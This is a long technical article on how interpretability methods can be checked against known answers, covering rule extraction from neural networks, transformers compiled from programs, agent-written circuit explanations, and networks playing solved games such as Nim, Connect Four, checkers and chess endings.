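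When the models' explanations of their own decisions were true, prompting for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the models' internals. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient methods, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input, added 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing (which maps how parts of the network influence one another) and the logit lens (which reads a provisional answer off an intermediate layer) brought no reliable benefit. The gradient scores tended to depend on whether a field affected the decision, while the other methods' outputs mostly depended on which field it was and what value it had. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient methods.

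Even the best result is rather small, given that each rule involved at most four of ten labelled fields.

### Writing a rule into a network

A network trained only on cases may have learned something other than the rule that generated them. Building the rule into the network before training can reduce this doubt. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, describes a method for doing this called KBANN, which dates from the early 1990s. KBANN turns each rule into an artificial neuron. Each required condition gets a weight of 4, and each forbidden condition gets a weight of −4. For a rule with P required conditions, the threshold is 4 × (P − ½).

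For example, a shortened benefit rule makes a claimant eligible if she is old enough, has paid her contributions, is the patient's spouse and is not absent from the UK. Three of these conditions must be true, so the threshold is 10. A claimant who meets all three and is in the UK produces a sum of 12, which is 2 above the threshold, so the neuron's output is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, a "yes". If she is not the spouse, the sum is 8 and the output is about 0.12, a "no". If she is the spouse but is abroad, the sum is 12 − 4 = 8, again a "no".

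When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own neuron, and another neuron with a threshold of 2 activates if any of them is active. KBANN then adds connections with weights near zero for whatever the rules leave out. It trains the network on examples in the usual way, which can change the weights where the examples contradict the rules.

Towell and Shavlik's main test concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where the cell's copying machinery attaches. A colleague had derived the rules from the biological literature. They required typical sequences in two regions, "minus-35" and "minus-10", and a further pattern called "conformation", which concerns the twist of the DNA. Real promoters rarely match the typical sequences exactly, so the rules rejected all 106 examples. They were right half the time because 53 of the examples were not promoters.

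The rules were still a useful starting point. KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. The rules were sparser for a second DNA problem, finding the points where the cell cuts out superfluous sequence. There KBANN did better than an ordinary network with little data, but about two percentage points worse with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a better solution.

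### Getting the rules out again

After training, the weights no longer correspond exactly to the original rules. Listing every set of inputs that is enough to exceed a neuron's threshold would give the new rules, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional input. Even a restricted search produced about 300 rules for each DNA problem.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) proposed a shorter form for extracted rules, "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Its method, MofN, groups connections with similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops groups that never affect the result. In one of the paper's examples, three connections have a weight of 6.1 and four have a weight of 1.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. One heavy connection and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy ones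 alone add up to 12.2. The light connections therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three". In a full network, MofN also readjusts the thresholds afterwards.

For the promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network, and they no longer included conformation. A program that revises rules directly, without a neural network, also dropped conformation, and another program could use it but seldom did. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the biological hypothesis was at fault. Because the three methods largely agreed, the extraction method is unlikely to have caused the omission. But all three learned from the same 106 examples, so the omission could still be a peculiarity of the data.

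To test against a known answer, Towell and Shavlik used the MONKS problems, artificial puzzles about 432 figures described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first puzzle, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. They gave KBANN five corrupted versions of this rule, for example with a condition missing or an unnecessary one added. After training, MofN recovered the original rule in four of the five cases and included some useless conditions in the fifth. In the second puzzle, a figure belongs if exactly two of six statements about it are true. For seven of the 15 corrupted versions of this rule, the networks could not learn even the training data. When the concept was learned, MofN extracted the correct rule.

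So extraction can recover a rule, but these were favourable conditions. The experimenters kept adding training cases until the network and the rules classified all 432 figures correctly or no more cases were left. MofN also needs a network that started from rules, because it takes the neurons' names from those rules and assumes that training has not changed what the neurons stand for.

### Four criteria, two of which can conflict

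Researchers usually judge extracted rules by four criteria, which *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) traces to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. *Accuracy* is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly. *Fidelity* is the share on which they agree with the network. *Consistency* means that rules extracted after different training runs give the same answers. *Comprehensibility* is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

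Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that the first two can conflict. If f_R(x) is the rules' answer to case x, f_N(x) the network's and h(x) the correct one, then

fidelity = 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)) and accuracy = 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ h(x)).

When the network gets a case wrong, the rules cannot agree with both the network's answer, f_N, and the correct answer, h. Suppose a network answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. Rules that copy it perfectly have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Rules that correct five of its ten mistakes and otherwise agree with it score 95% on both. Perfectly accurate rules have a fidelity of 90%.

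Zhou proposes choosing between fidelity and accuracy according to what the rules are for. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, since the network is only a means of getting one. If the aim is to understand how the network works, accuracy should be ignored, and rules that do better than the network are a bad sign.

Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples overall, but on only 10% of those that the network got wrong. (The paper gives 98% for the examples that the network got right, so one of these figures must be slightly off, as the overall figure cannot exceed both of the others.) Because there are only two possible answers, the rules are right whenever they disagree with a wrong network. This is welcome if the goal is to improve the biologists' rules, but it makes the rules almost useless for explaining the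 network's mistakes, which an auditor would most want explained. Overall fidelity is still high because the network made so few mistakes.

Researchers later developed many more such methods. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) count 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from neural networks and similar models, and 117 for putting it into them. According to d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, interest in extraction declined because searching for combinations of inputs does not scale to the size of current networks.

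In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains small networks while pushing their weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so that many neurons compute exactly an "and" or an "or" in a logic with degrees of truth. On the third MONKS problem, one network turned into a formula that amounts to "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue", with an accuracy of 97.2%. Leandro writes that this correctly captures the true rule, but the full rule also admits figures with a green jacket and a sword, whatever their body shape. The formula therefore misses 12 of the 432 figures, which matches the reported accuracy (420/432). As with the welfare networks, accuracy was high despite a missing condition, but here anybody who knows the full rule can see the omission by reading the formula.

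### Transformers compiled from programs

In all of these experiments, training determines the final weights, so nobody can be certain of the mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that removes this uncertainty by converting programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer consists of attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to these parts. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Tracr turns a step that selects positions into an attention matrix, and a function with finitely many possible inputs into a lookup table.

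One simple program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "a x x b", the answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the transformer version, an MLP in the first layer marks each x with a 1, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position. A correct explanation has to attribute the marking to the MLP and the averaging to the attention head.

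Programs other than the original can also be right answers. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from transformer weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Requiring an exact match would therefore reject many valid answers, but accepting every equivalent program is too lenient for judging a mechanism, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps.

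Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore offers 86 transformers trained to imitate a known program part by part. During training, the researchers replace one component's activations with those from another input, and adjust the weights until the output changes as it would in the compiled model. They also penalise any influence from components that should not affect the output. The trained networks have more natural weights than compiled ones and a known *circuit*, the set of components that computes the output.

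*InterpBench* compares methods that search for circuits automatically. One of them, ACDC, removes connections and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It identified the true circuits substantially better than both tested versions of subnetwork probing, but its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients.

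These methods find the components but do not explain what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language model agents explain the components. They used 84 of the *InterpBench* networks, with a total of 163 components, and left out two networks whose circuit is so well known that an agent might remember the answer. For each component, the agent examines the activations, proposes a function, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. It then picks one of five labels for the component, describes its role, and says what the whole network does.

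| Model | Correct label | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels were easier to guess than they appear from these figures. Three of them (mapper, combiner and indicator) occur 120 times in total, which is exactly the number of MLPs, and the other two (aggregator and router) occur 43 times, the number of attention components. So a component's type seems to rule out some labels. Someone who called every MLP a mapper and every attention component an aggregator would be right 104 times out of 163, or 64%, without looking at any activations.

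The descriptions are a stricter test, on which the best agent averaged only slightly better than "partially correct". The scores for identifying the task are harder to interpret, because the agents also saw examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and these are enough to guess some tasks without using interpretability methods. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They failed more often later, because their tests were incomplete, their code crashed, or they never settled their hypotheses.

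### Do hand-made networks resemble trained ones?

A method might do well on all these networks and still fail on an ordinary one, because hand-made networks are unusually tidy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr keeps the program's variables at right angles to one another in the activations. In trained networks, several features often share the same neurons. Training can also lead to a different solution of the same task. RASP's inventors compared their programs with transformers trained on the same tasks and found that the attention patterns were similar to varying degrees, with only a partial match for reversing a string. The same objection applies to game-playing networks whose weights researchers have set by hand.

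One response is to make the networks more like ordinary trained ones. *Tracr* can compress its models so that variables have to share dimensions, and *InterpBench* retrains them. This makes the weights more realistic, but *InterpBench* also penalises any effect that components outside the circuit have on the output, which removes the backup routes that make real networks hard to analyse.

*InterpBench* also argues that if a method can't find the right circuit in these networks, it won't give faithful results in leading language models. Zhong and colleagues defend their decision trees in the same way. If this is right, failing such a benchmark is informative, but passing it proves little. However, the argument assumes that the artificial case is easier in every respect, which isn't always true. Zhong and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders, trained on the language model before it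 learned the hidden rule. These may have done badly because they had no features for the rule, and autoencoders trained on the final models might do better.

The most direct response is to also test the method on an ordinary network. Khan and colleagues ran their agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model that nobody had built around a program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. The answer key was an earlier analysis by other researchers, which may contain mistakes. It had also been published, so the agents may have remembered some of it, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

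## Does a solved game supply reasons or only answers?

A researcher who has the conditions of a welfare benefit or a decision tree knows what a network should have learned. Solved games are more reliable references because a proof or exhaustive computation establishes the right answers, but some contain only outcomes. With those games, a researcher can mark a network's moves as right or wrong but has no list of conditions to look for inside the network.

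*Checkers Is Solved* also describes *ultra-weakly solved* games, a lower degree than weakly or strongly solved, in which people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, is a win for the first player, but nobody knows the winning strategy for large boards. Go-moku (five in a row) is weakly solved because a program can force the win from the starting position. The African game awari is strongly solved.

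These degrees measure how many positions have an answer, not how far anyone can understand the answers. One sentence strongly solves Nim, while a table with more than 100,000 entries strongly solves the chess ending of king and rook against king.

### Nim has one rule for every position

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Mathematicians state the rule for losing positions using the *exclusive-or* of the pile sizes. If the sizes are written in binary and lined up in columns, the exclusive-or is the binary number with a 1 in each column that has an odd number of ones and a 0 in the others. The player to move is losing if this number is zero.

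Piles of 7, 4 and 1 matches are 111, 100 and 001 in binary. The left and right columns each have two ones, but the middle column has only one, so the exclusive-or is 010 and the player to move can win. To do so, the player has to flip the middle digit of one pile. Flipping it in the 4 or the 1 would add matches. Flipping it in the 7 gives 101, or 5, so the only winning move is to take two matches from the largest pile.

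This works because a player who has made every column even can do so again after any move by the opponent. The opponent must change exactly one pile, which changes at least one digit and makes that column odd. The player then finds the leftmost odd column, chooses a pile with a 1 there, and flips that pile's digit in every odd column. The leftmost of these digits goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. The matches eventually run out, and since every column is even when none are left, the player takes the last match and the opponent has no move.

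This argument covers any number of piles of any size. It also lets an interpretability researcher test whether a network's activations record which columns are odd, and whether changing that record changes the network's move.

### Connect Four: nine proven rules and a search

In Connect Four, players drop pieces into the columns of an upright board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The standard board has seven columns and six rows. In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) formulated nine strategic rules, proved each one, and built them into a program called VICTOR.

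Two of the rules are enough for a toy board with four columns, a to d, and two rows. White moves first and can win only by filling a row.

- *Claimeven* applies to an empty square in an even-numbered row with another empty square below it. Black waits for White to fill the lower square and then takes the upper one. By claiming c2 in this way, Black blocks the second row.
- *Baseinverse* applies to two squares that are both available for the next move. White cannot take both in one turn, so when White takes one, Black takes the other. Applied to a1 and b1, this blocks the first row.

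Black also answers d1 with d2, a2 with b2, and b2 with a2. Every White move now has a reply, so Black never has to play c1 and give up c2. This proves that Black can at least draw, without examining any sequence of moves.

Rules used together must not compete for the same squares. If Black also relied on Claimeven for a2, a White piece on a1 would require replies on both b1 and a2. VICTOR therefore lists every possible use of the nine rules, identifies conflicts, and looks for a compatible set that blocks every line still open to the opponent, out of 69 on the standard board. If it finds one, it has both a proof and a plan for playing the rest of the game. Otherwise, the rules prove nothing about the position.

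Allis insisted on proofs because sensible rules can be wrong. His example is a set of four rules for tic-tac-toe: win if you can, otherwise block the opponent's win, otherwise take the centre, otherwise prefer a corner to an edge. A player who moves second and follows these rules can lose. If the opponent opens in a corner, the player takes the centre. If the opponent then takes the opposite corner, the player takes one of the two remaining corners, and the opponent takes the last one, which creates two threats at once. A network that departed from these rules at the right moment would play better than its reference.

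Allis's proven rules alone were enough to show that Black can at least draw against any opening move on six small board sizes, from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6. On a board with seven columns and four rows, his program VICTOR also had to examine about thirty positions. When Allis looked into why the rules worked so well on the small boards, he found a simple drawing strategy for every board with at most six columns and an even number of rows, which a table of results for one board could not have provided.

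The standard board was much harder. The rules still guarantee Black at least a draw if White opens outside the middle column, but they do not settle the result if White opens in it. For that opening, VICTOR had to search through sequences of moves until it reached positions that the rules could decide. The winning variations took about 350 hours to compute and showed that White can force a win. This surprised two expert players, who had thought that Black could at least draw. To play perfectly, VICTOR uses a database of about half a million positions and applies the rules to positions that are not in it. So late in the game it can explain a win by pointing to blocked lines and claimed squares, but only the search justifies the early moves.

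Connect Four can be solved without strategic rules. A few days before Allis's thesis went to print, James Allen announced that a brute-force program had reached the same result after checking about six billion positions. A website described in Connect 4 Solver's *Rules of the Game* now computes the exact outcome of any position, with a score that gives the number of moves left, but only some positions have short proofs.

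### The checkers proof covers only part of the game

The proof for checkers relies almost entirely on search. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start until they reached positions in this database. The rules make this easier because players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly.

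The forward search could skip most of the game. A proof that Black can at least draw needs only one adequate Black move in each position, but it must cover every White reply. The same holds for White with the roles reversed. For example, one of Black's seven opening moves is 09-13 (square 9 to square 13). White's reply 22-17 leads to a proven draw, and all six alternatives give Black at least a draw, so 09-13 is a draw. For each of Black's other opening moves, the search only had to find one White reply that prevents a Black win. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

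This makes checkers weakly solved. The database contains 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes, but that is only about one in 13 million of all positions. Outside the database, the proof covers only the lines of play it needs. If one side makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how the other side can win. This seriously limits its use for testing a network, because an imperfect network will reach positions that the proof does not cover.

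Even the database records only whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw, not how many moves it takes to reach that result. In one ten-piece position, a forced win takes 279 *plies* (a ply is one move by one player). A program that knew only which positions were won could move back and forth between them forever.

The proof gives a reason for the draw in the logical sense, since each step follows from others that a computer can check. But the steps are about individual positions and contain no general idea like "claim the even squares". The stored part alone has about ten million positions, and a program has to recompute the rest on request, which takes about two minutes per search.

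### How an endgame table is computed

Chess endgame tables usually record the distance to the end of the game as well as whether a position is a win, a loss or a draw. The following example uses king and rook against king. A king moves one square in any direction, a rook moves any distance along a row or column, and the kings may never stand next to each other. Columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8.

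1. *Find the checkmates.* Suppose White's king is on c7 and the rook on a1, with Black's king on a7 and Black to move. The rook attacks the whole a-column, and White's king guards b6, b7 and b8. Black is in check and has no legal move, so the entry is "lost in 0".
2. *Step back to White's move.* If the rook is on h1 instead and it is White's turn, White can move it to a1 and reach the position in step 1. The entry is "mate in 1".
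3. *Step back to Black's move.* Now put Black's king on a8, with White's pieces still on c7 and h1 and Black to move. The only legal move is to a7, which leads to the position in step 2. The entry is "lost in 1".
4. *Continue.* If White's king is on d7 instead of c7 and it is White's turn, there is no immediate mate, but White can move the king to c7 and reach the position in step 3. The entry is "mate in 2".

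When White has several winning moves, the entry depends on the quickest, and when all of Black's moves lose, it depends on the one that delays the loss longest. The program repeats these steps until it finds no new wins or losses.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Edwards' Tablebases* describes a set of tables from the early 1990s, with a separate file for each combination of pieces and side to move. Each position has a one-byte entry that means "mate in N", "mated in N", "draw" or "illegal". The entry does not include the best move, so a program has to look up the position after each legal move and choose the one in which the opponent gets mated soonest.

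Researchers can use a table like this to count a network's mistakes exactly, as Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) did with the chess program Leela Chess Zero in *On the Road to Perfection*. They can also justify each entry by the forced moves that follow. But the justification for one position may be useless for another where a single piece is one square further away, so a researcher who wants to know what a network should have noticed needs something more general.

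### Turning tables back into rules

AI researchers have tried to compress chess endings into rules since the 1970s. Donald Michie set one such task, which led to ID3, the learning program described in Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). ID3 starts from classified examples, such as positions labelled "lost" or "not lost". It picks the question that best separates the two groups, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each branch. Quinlan's examples of tasks for such programs include determining whether a chess position is won, lost or drawn.

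For king and rook against king and knight, Quinlan obtained decision trees that recognise lost positions correctly and very quickly, but only when the loss comes within two or three plies. The method depended on somebody supplying the right questions about a position, because a tree cannot be correct if none of the available questions distinguishes a lost position from a safe one. Quinlan's work on finding these questions automatically was only preliminary.

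A correct tree can also be too complicated to read. A later, "structured" approach, in which chess experts supplied the examples, produced rules that people could understand. These rules correctly classified endings that players of international master strength find difficult, including king and pawn against king and rook with the pawn one step from promotion.

Knowing that a position is won is different from knowing how to win it. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, proposed a way to automatically divide an ending into stages with different objectives. A human player with a king and rook, for example, might first drive the enemy king to the edge of the board and only then look for mate. Their method derives a separate evaluation function for each stage, and a program uses these functions when looking ahead.

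They wanted the resulting play to be instructive and to reach its goals reliably, though not necessarily as fast as possible. A strategy like this can win every time without always choosing the move the table ranks best. So before marking a network's move as wrong, a researcher has to decide whether the move must win as quickly as possible or only preserve the win. The table can be used to check either standard, and a network that has learned sensible stages could do well at preserving the win but badly at winning quickly.

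### Counting the exceptions to the rules

A study from November 2026 measured how much of perfect play a short list of rules can cover. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, write out the weights of game-playing networks without training them. (One of the ten, for tic-tac-toe, came from earlier work.)

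The networks use neurons much like those of KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik built from rules. For *k* yes-or-no inputs, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)) outputs 1 only if all the inputs are 1, so it acts as an "and". Exclusive-or takes two neurons:

max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1).

This gives 0 if a and b are both 0, 1 if only one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are 1.

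The language model ranked tactical rules by priority and turned them into such neurons. For tic-tac-toe, the order is to win, block, create two threats at once, prevent the opponent from doing so, then take the centre, the corner opposite the opponent, any corner, and a side. Each rule has at least 100 times the weight of the next, so the lower rules together can never outweigh a higher one. A solver then computes perfect play and compares it with the moves the rules produce. Wherever the rules produce a wrong move, the network gets an extra neuron that responds only to that position and selects the right one. The number of these exceptions indicates how much the rules leave unexplained.

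| Game | Positions | Exceptions | Exceptions per 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board, three in a line | 104,399 | 751 | 7.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 17.7 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 | 47.3 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 boxes | 4,095 | 556 | 135.8 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 | 890 |
| King and rook against king | 175,168 | one per position | 1,000 |
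| King and queen against king | 144,508 | one per position | 1,000 |

The first six networks play perfectly, as exhaustive checks confirmed. (Garrido Merchán left out checkers, describing it as completely solved with a database of all its legal positions, which is wrong on both counts.)

The last column gives only an upper bound on how far each game lacks reasons, because each figure counts the exceptions that one particular set of rules needed, and better rules might need fewer. In Dots and Boxes, players draw lines between dots and score by completing boxes. Completing a box whenever possible sounds like an obvious rule, but it is sometimes better to leave a box and force the opponent into a worse position. When Claude Opus 5 attempted the same game independently, it chose different rules and needed 367 exceptions instead of 556. For the small Connect Four board, both models needed 751.

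Wythoff's game shows how misleading a high figure can be. It is like Nim with two piles, except that a player may also take the same number of matches from both. The player to move is losing if the piles contain ⌊nφ⌋ and ⌊nφ²⌋ matches for some whole number n, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio and the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 1, 2 and 3, this gives piles of 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 4 and 7. From piles of 7 and 5, one winning move is to take four from the larger pile, leaving 3 and 5. Perfect play therefore follows a compact rule, as in Nim, but the network has 57 exceptions for 64 positions.

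Nim's rule is easy to build from these neurons, but Wythoff's is not. Wythoff's formula uses the golden ratio, which is irrational, so a fixed network with weights of limited precision cannot compute the formula for every n. The language model therefore stored a move for each of the 57 positions in which the player to move can win; no move helps in the other seven. A shorter table would have been enough, because the model could have stored only the seven losing positions and picked a move that leads to one of them.

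Garrido Merchán writes that the paper proves, for Wythoff's game but not the others, that no permitted set of rules does better. The argument shows only that, with a fixed set of rules, the number of exceptions must keep growing as the piles get larger. It does not show that piles of up to seven need 57 exceptions. In that range, replacing φ with 8/5 and φ² with 13/5 gives the same losing positions, and the first error comes at n = 13.

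The figure of 1,000 for the chess endings is even less informative, because it describes a network that stores a move for every position and uses no rules. It is not a count of the failures left by the best possible rules. Claude Opus 5 built such networks from endgame tables, and they force mate from every position within the known maximum of 16 moves with a rook and 10 with a queen.

Other results do show that these endings are hard to play by rules of this kind. The networks that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for them never made an illegal move. When mate in one was available, the rook network found it 84.9% of the time and the queen network always did. But across all positions, the rook network's move brought mate closer only 7% of the time, and the queen network's only 39%. Some of the other moves may have preserved the win, so this is a stricter standard than the one for the first six games.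 In full games against the most damaging replies, however, the queen network delivered mate only 9.13% of the time. The rook network did so only 0.57% of the time and often lost its rook.

Garrido Merchán attributes this to planning. The rules score each move by its immediate effects, while mating a lone king can take a long series of moves that make sense only together. The rules had a similar problem on the standard Connect Four board, which has too many positions for a table of exceptions. They won more than 99% of games against random moves but lost all 800 against a program that looked four plies ahead. Allis's proven rules also had to be combined with search on that board.

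People have usable principles for the simplest chess endings. Allis remarks that writers on computer chess assume mating with a king and queen is very easy. A human player combines such principles with looking a few moves ahead and does not mind taking longer than necessary, whereas these networks had to choose a move in a single pass. Counting their exceptions therefore cannot show whether an ending has an explanation that people could use.

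## When a network plays a solved game well, has it learned why the moves win?

The networks that Garrido Merchán tested had strategic rules in their weights from the start. Most game-playing networks instead learn by playing against themselves, without being given any strategy. An exact solution shows how often such a network goes wrong, but we need more evidence to tell whether it has learned the reasons for the right moves.

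### Leela Chess Zero against the endgame tables

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Its network's two main outputs are a *policy*, which gives each legal move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the result of the game. In normal play, the program uses both outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search through promising continuations, then plays the move the search visited most often.

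Haque and colleagues tested Leela on nine endings with three or four pieces, using only positions in which the player to move can spoil the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training. They also compared the policy's top-ranked move with the move chosen after 400 steps of search, or "simulations". The table gives the number of mistakes in six of the endings.

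| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against nothing | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 |
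| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

Across all four-piece endings, the weak network without search made mistakes in about 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.23%. With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions.

Haque and colleagues looked more closely at the ending of queen against rook. With search, the network made mistakes only in positions where the mate to be reached or avoided was many moves away. Without search, it erred more at distances to mate that few positions have. This would fit a network that learns best from the kinds of positions that are common in its training, but rare distances may also be harder, and the researchers did not count how often each kind of position came up in training.

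Search sometimes made Leela's choice of move worse. In one position, the policy preferred the winning pawn move, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a king move that only draws, because the value output was too high for the position after the king move. With 2,700 simulations or more, Leela played the pawn move again.

### The right outcome, the right move and the quickest win

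The perfect result for king and rook against king is less impressive than it looks, because White can spoil this win only by letting the enemy king capture the rook or by giving stalemate. A network that avoids both makes no mistakes by Haque and colleagues' definition, even if it moves its pieces back and forth forever without giving mate. They left open how often Leela preserves a win but moves further from mate.

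An exact solution can be used to check whether the network correctly identifies who is winning, as well as whether its moves preserve the result and win as fast as possible. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a score used by Connect Four solvers that covers all three. On the standard board, a player who can win at once scores (43 − m)/2, where m is the number of discs already played. A win with the eighth disc is worth 18, and a win with the last disc is worth 1. Draws score 0, and losses have negative scores. A network that picks a column worth 1 over a column worth 18 preserves the win but chooses the slowest one.

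*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) applies both standards to a model that draws its move on a picture of the board. One measure counts only a best column as correct, while the other allows any move that keeps a won position won and a drawn one drawn. The second seems fairer to AlphaZero-style networks because their training usually rewards a slow win as much as a quick one.

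A network's skill at judging who is winning can also differ from its skill at choosing good moves. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained networks on Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex and scored them with perfect solvers. They compared AlphaZero with a simpler method that learns only values. For each position, the simpler method looks one move ahead, takes the best of the network's current value estimates, and trains the network towards it.

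They measured the average error of the values, how much each chosen move gave away (its *regret*), and how often the player did worse against a perfect opponent than perfect play from the opening would have done. The simpler method learned more accurate values in both games. In Hex it also chose better moves, and beat the strongest AlphaZero version by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. In Connect Four it lost by 0.09, but AlphaZero had the help of search there, with 512 network evaluations per move against at most seven for the simpler method.

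Boige and colleagues also note that values can be wrong by the same amount everywhere and still lead to perfect moves. All of these measures assess how good the network's judgements are, but none of them shows what the judgements are based on.

### Why a one-line rule is hard to learn

Nim allows a more direct test, because a single rule explains every winning move. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven piles. The first five piles had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 matches, the sixth had 11, and the seventh had 13.

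They distinguish a *champion*, who wins from the starting position, from an *expert*, who finds the best move in any position. Suppose a board has one pile of two matches and a hundred piles of one. The first player can win by taking the pile of two. Every later move removes exactly one match, so the opponent takes the first of the hundred and the first player takes the last. A network that has memorised this opening move is a champion, even if it cannot tell an odd number of piles from an even one.

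The trained programs were better at beating opponents than at judging positions. Their ratings against earlier versions of themselves rose, although progress stalled with seven piles. But the value output predicted the winner correctly in only about 90% of positions with five piles, a little over 60% with six, and roughly 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The policy was also hardly better than choosing moves at random with seven piles.

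Even with five piles, the program had serious gaps. In the starting position, the policy gave 97.9% to the only winning move, taking the whole pile of 9. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the 9, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. In more than four million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times. (The paper's own key has a slip: for the seven-pile start, it lists taking seven from the pile of 9 as a winning move, but the rule says three.)

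The difficulty comes from *parity*, which is whether a column of binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. Suppose a column has five random digits and a network has learned to account for four of them. The fifth digit reverses the answer half the time, so the network is right in 50% of cases, the same as if it had learned nothing. Training improves a network by small steps that each raise its score a little, but partial knowledge of parity doesn't raise the score at all. In chess, by contrast, a network that only counts pieces predicts results better than chance.

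Self-play makes this worse because the program labels every position by who went on to win the game, and early in training the players are so bad that many labels are wrong. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's performance on parity to chance.

They ran two control experiments with five piles. In one, they replaced the network with lookup tables and left the rest of the training unchanged. The policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network, so self-play was not the main obstacle. In the other, they changed the game so that each player owns certain piles and does best by taking one match at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

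The second control does not fully isolate parity. The network receives each match as a separate 1, so in ordinary Nim it also has to work out the binary digits of each pile, which the modified game never requires. Garrido Merchán's network played three-pile Nim perfectly with weights that a language model had written. At least at that size, a network can represent the rule and the hard part is finding it through training, although Zhou and Riis describe the problem as a "representational bottleneck".

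### Looking for Allis's rules inside a network

No published study appears to have compared the internals of a Connect Four or checkers network with Allis's rules or the checkers databases. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closest. It grades explanation methods on Connect Four by having each method choose which discs' colours a network is shown, then playing the methods against each other. This tests whether a method finds the important discs, but not whether the network has a concept such as Claimeven, Allis's rule for taking the square above the opponent's disc.

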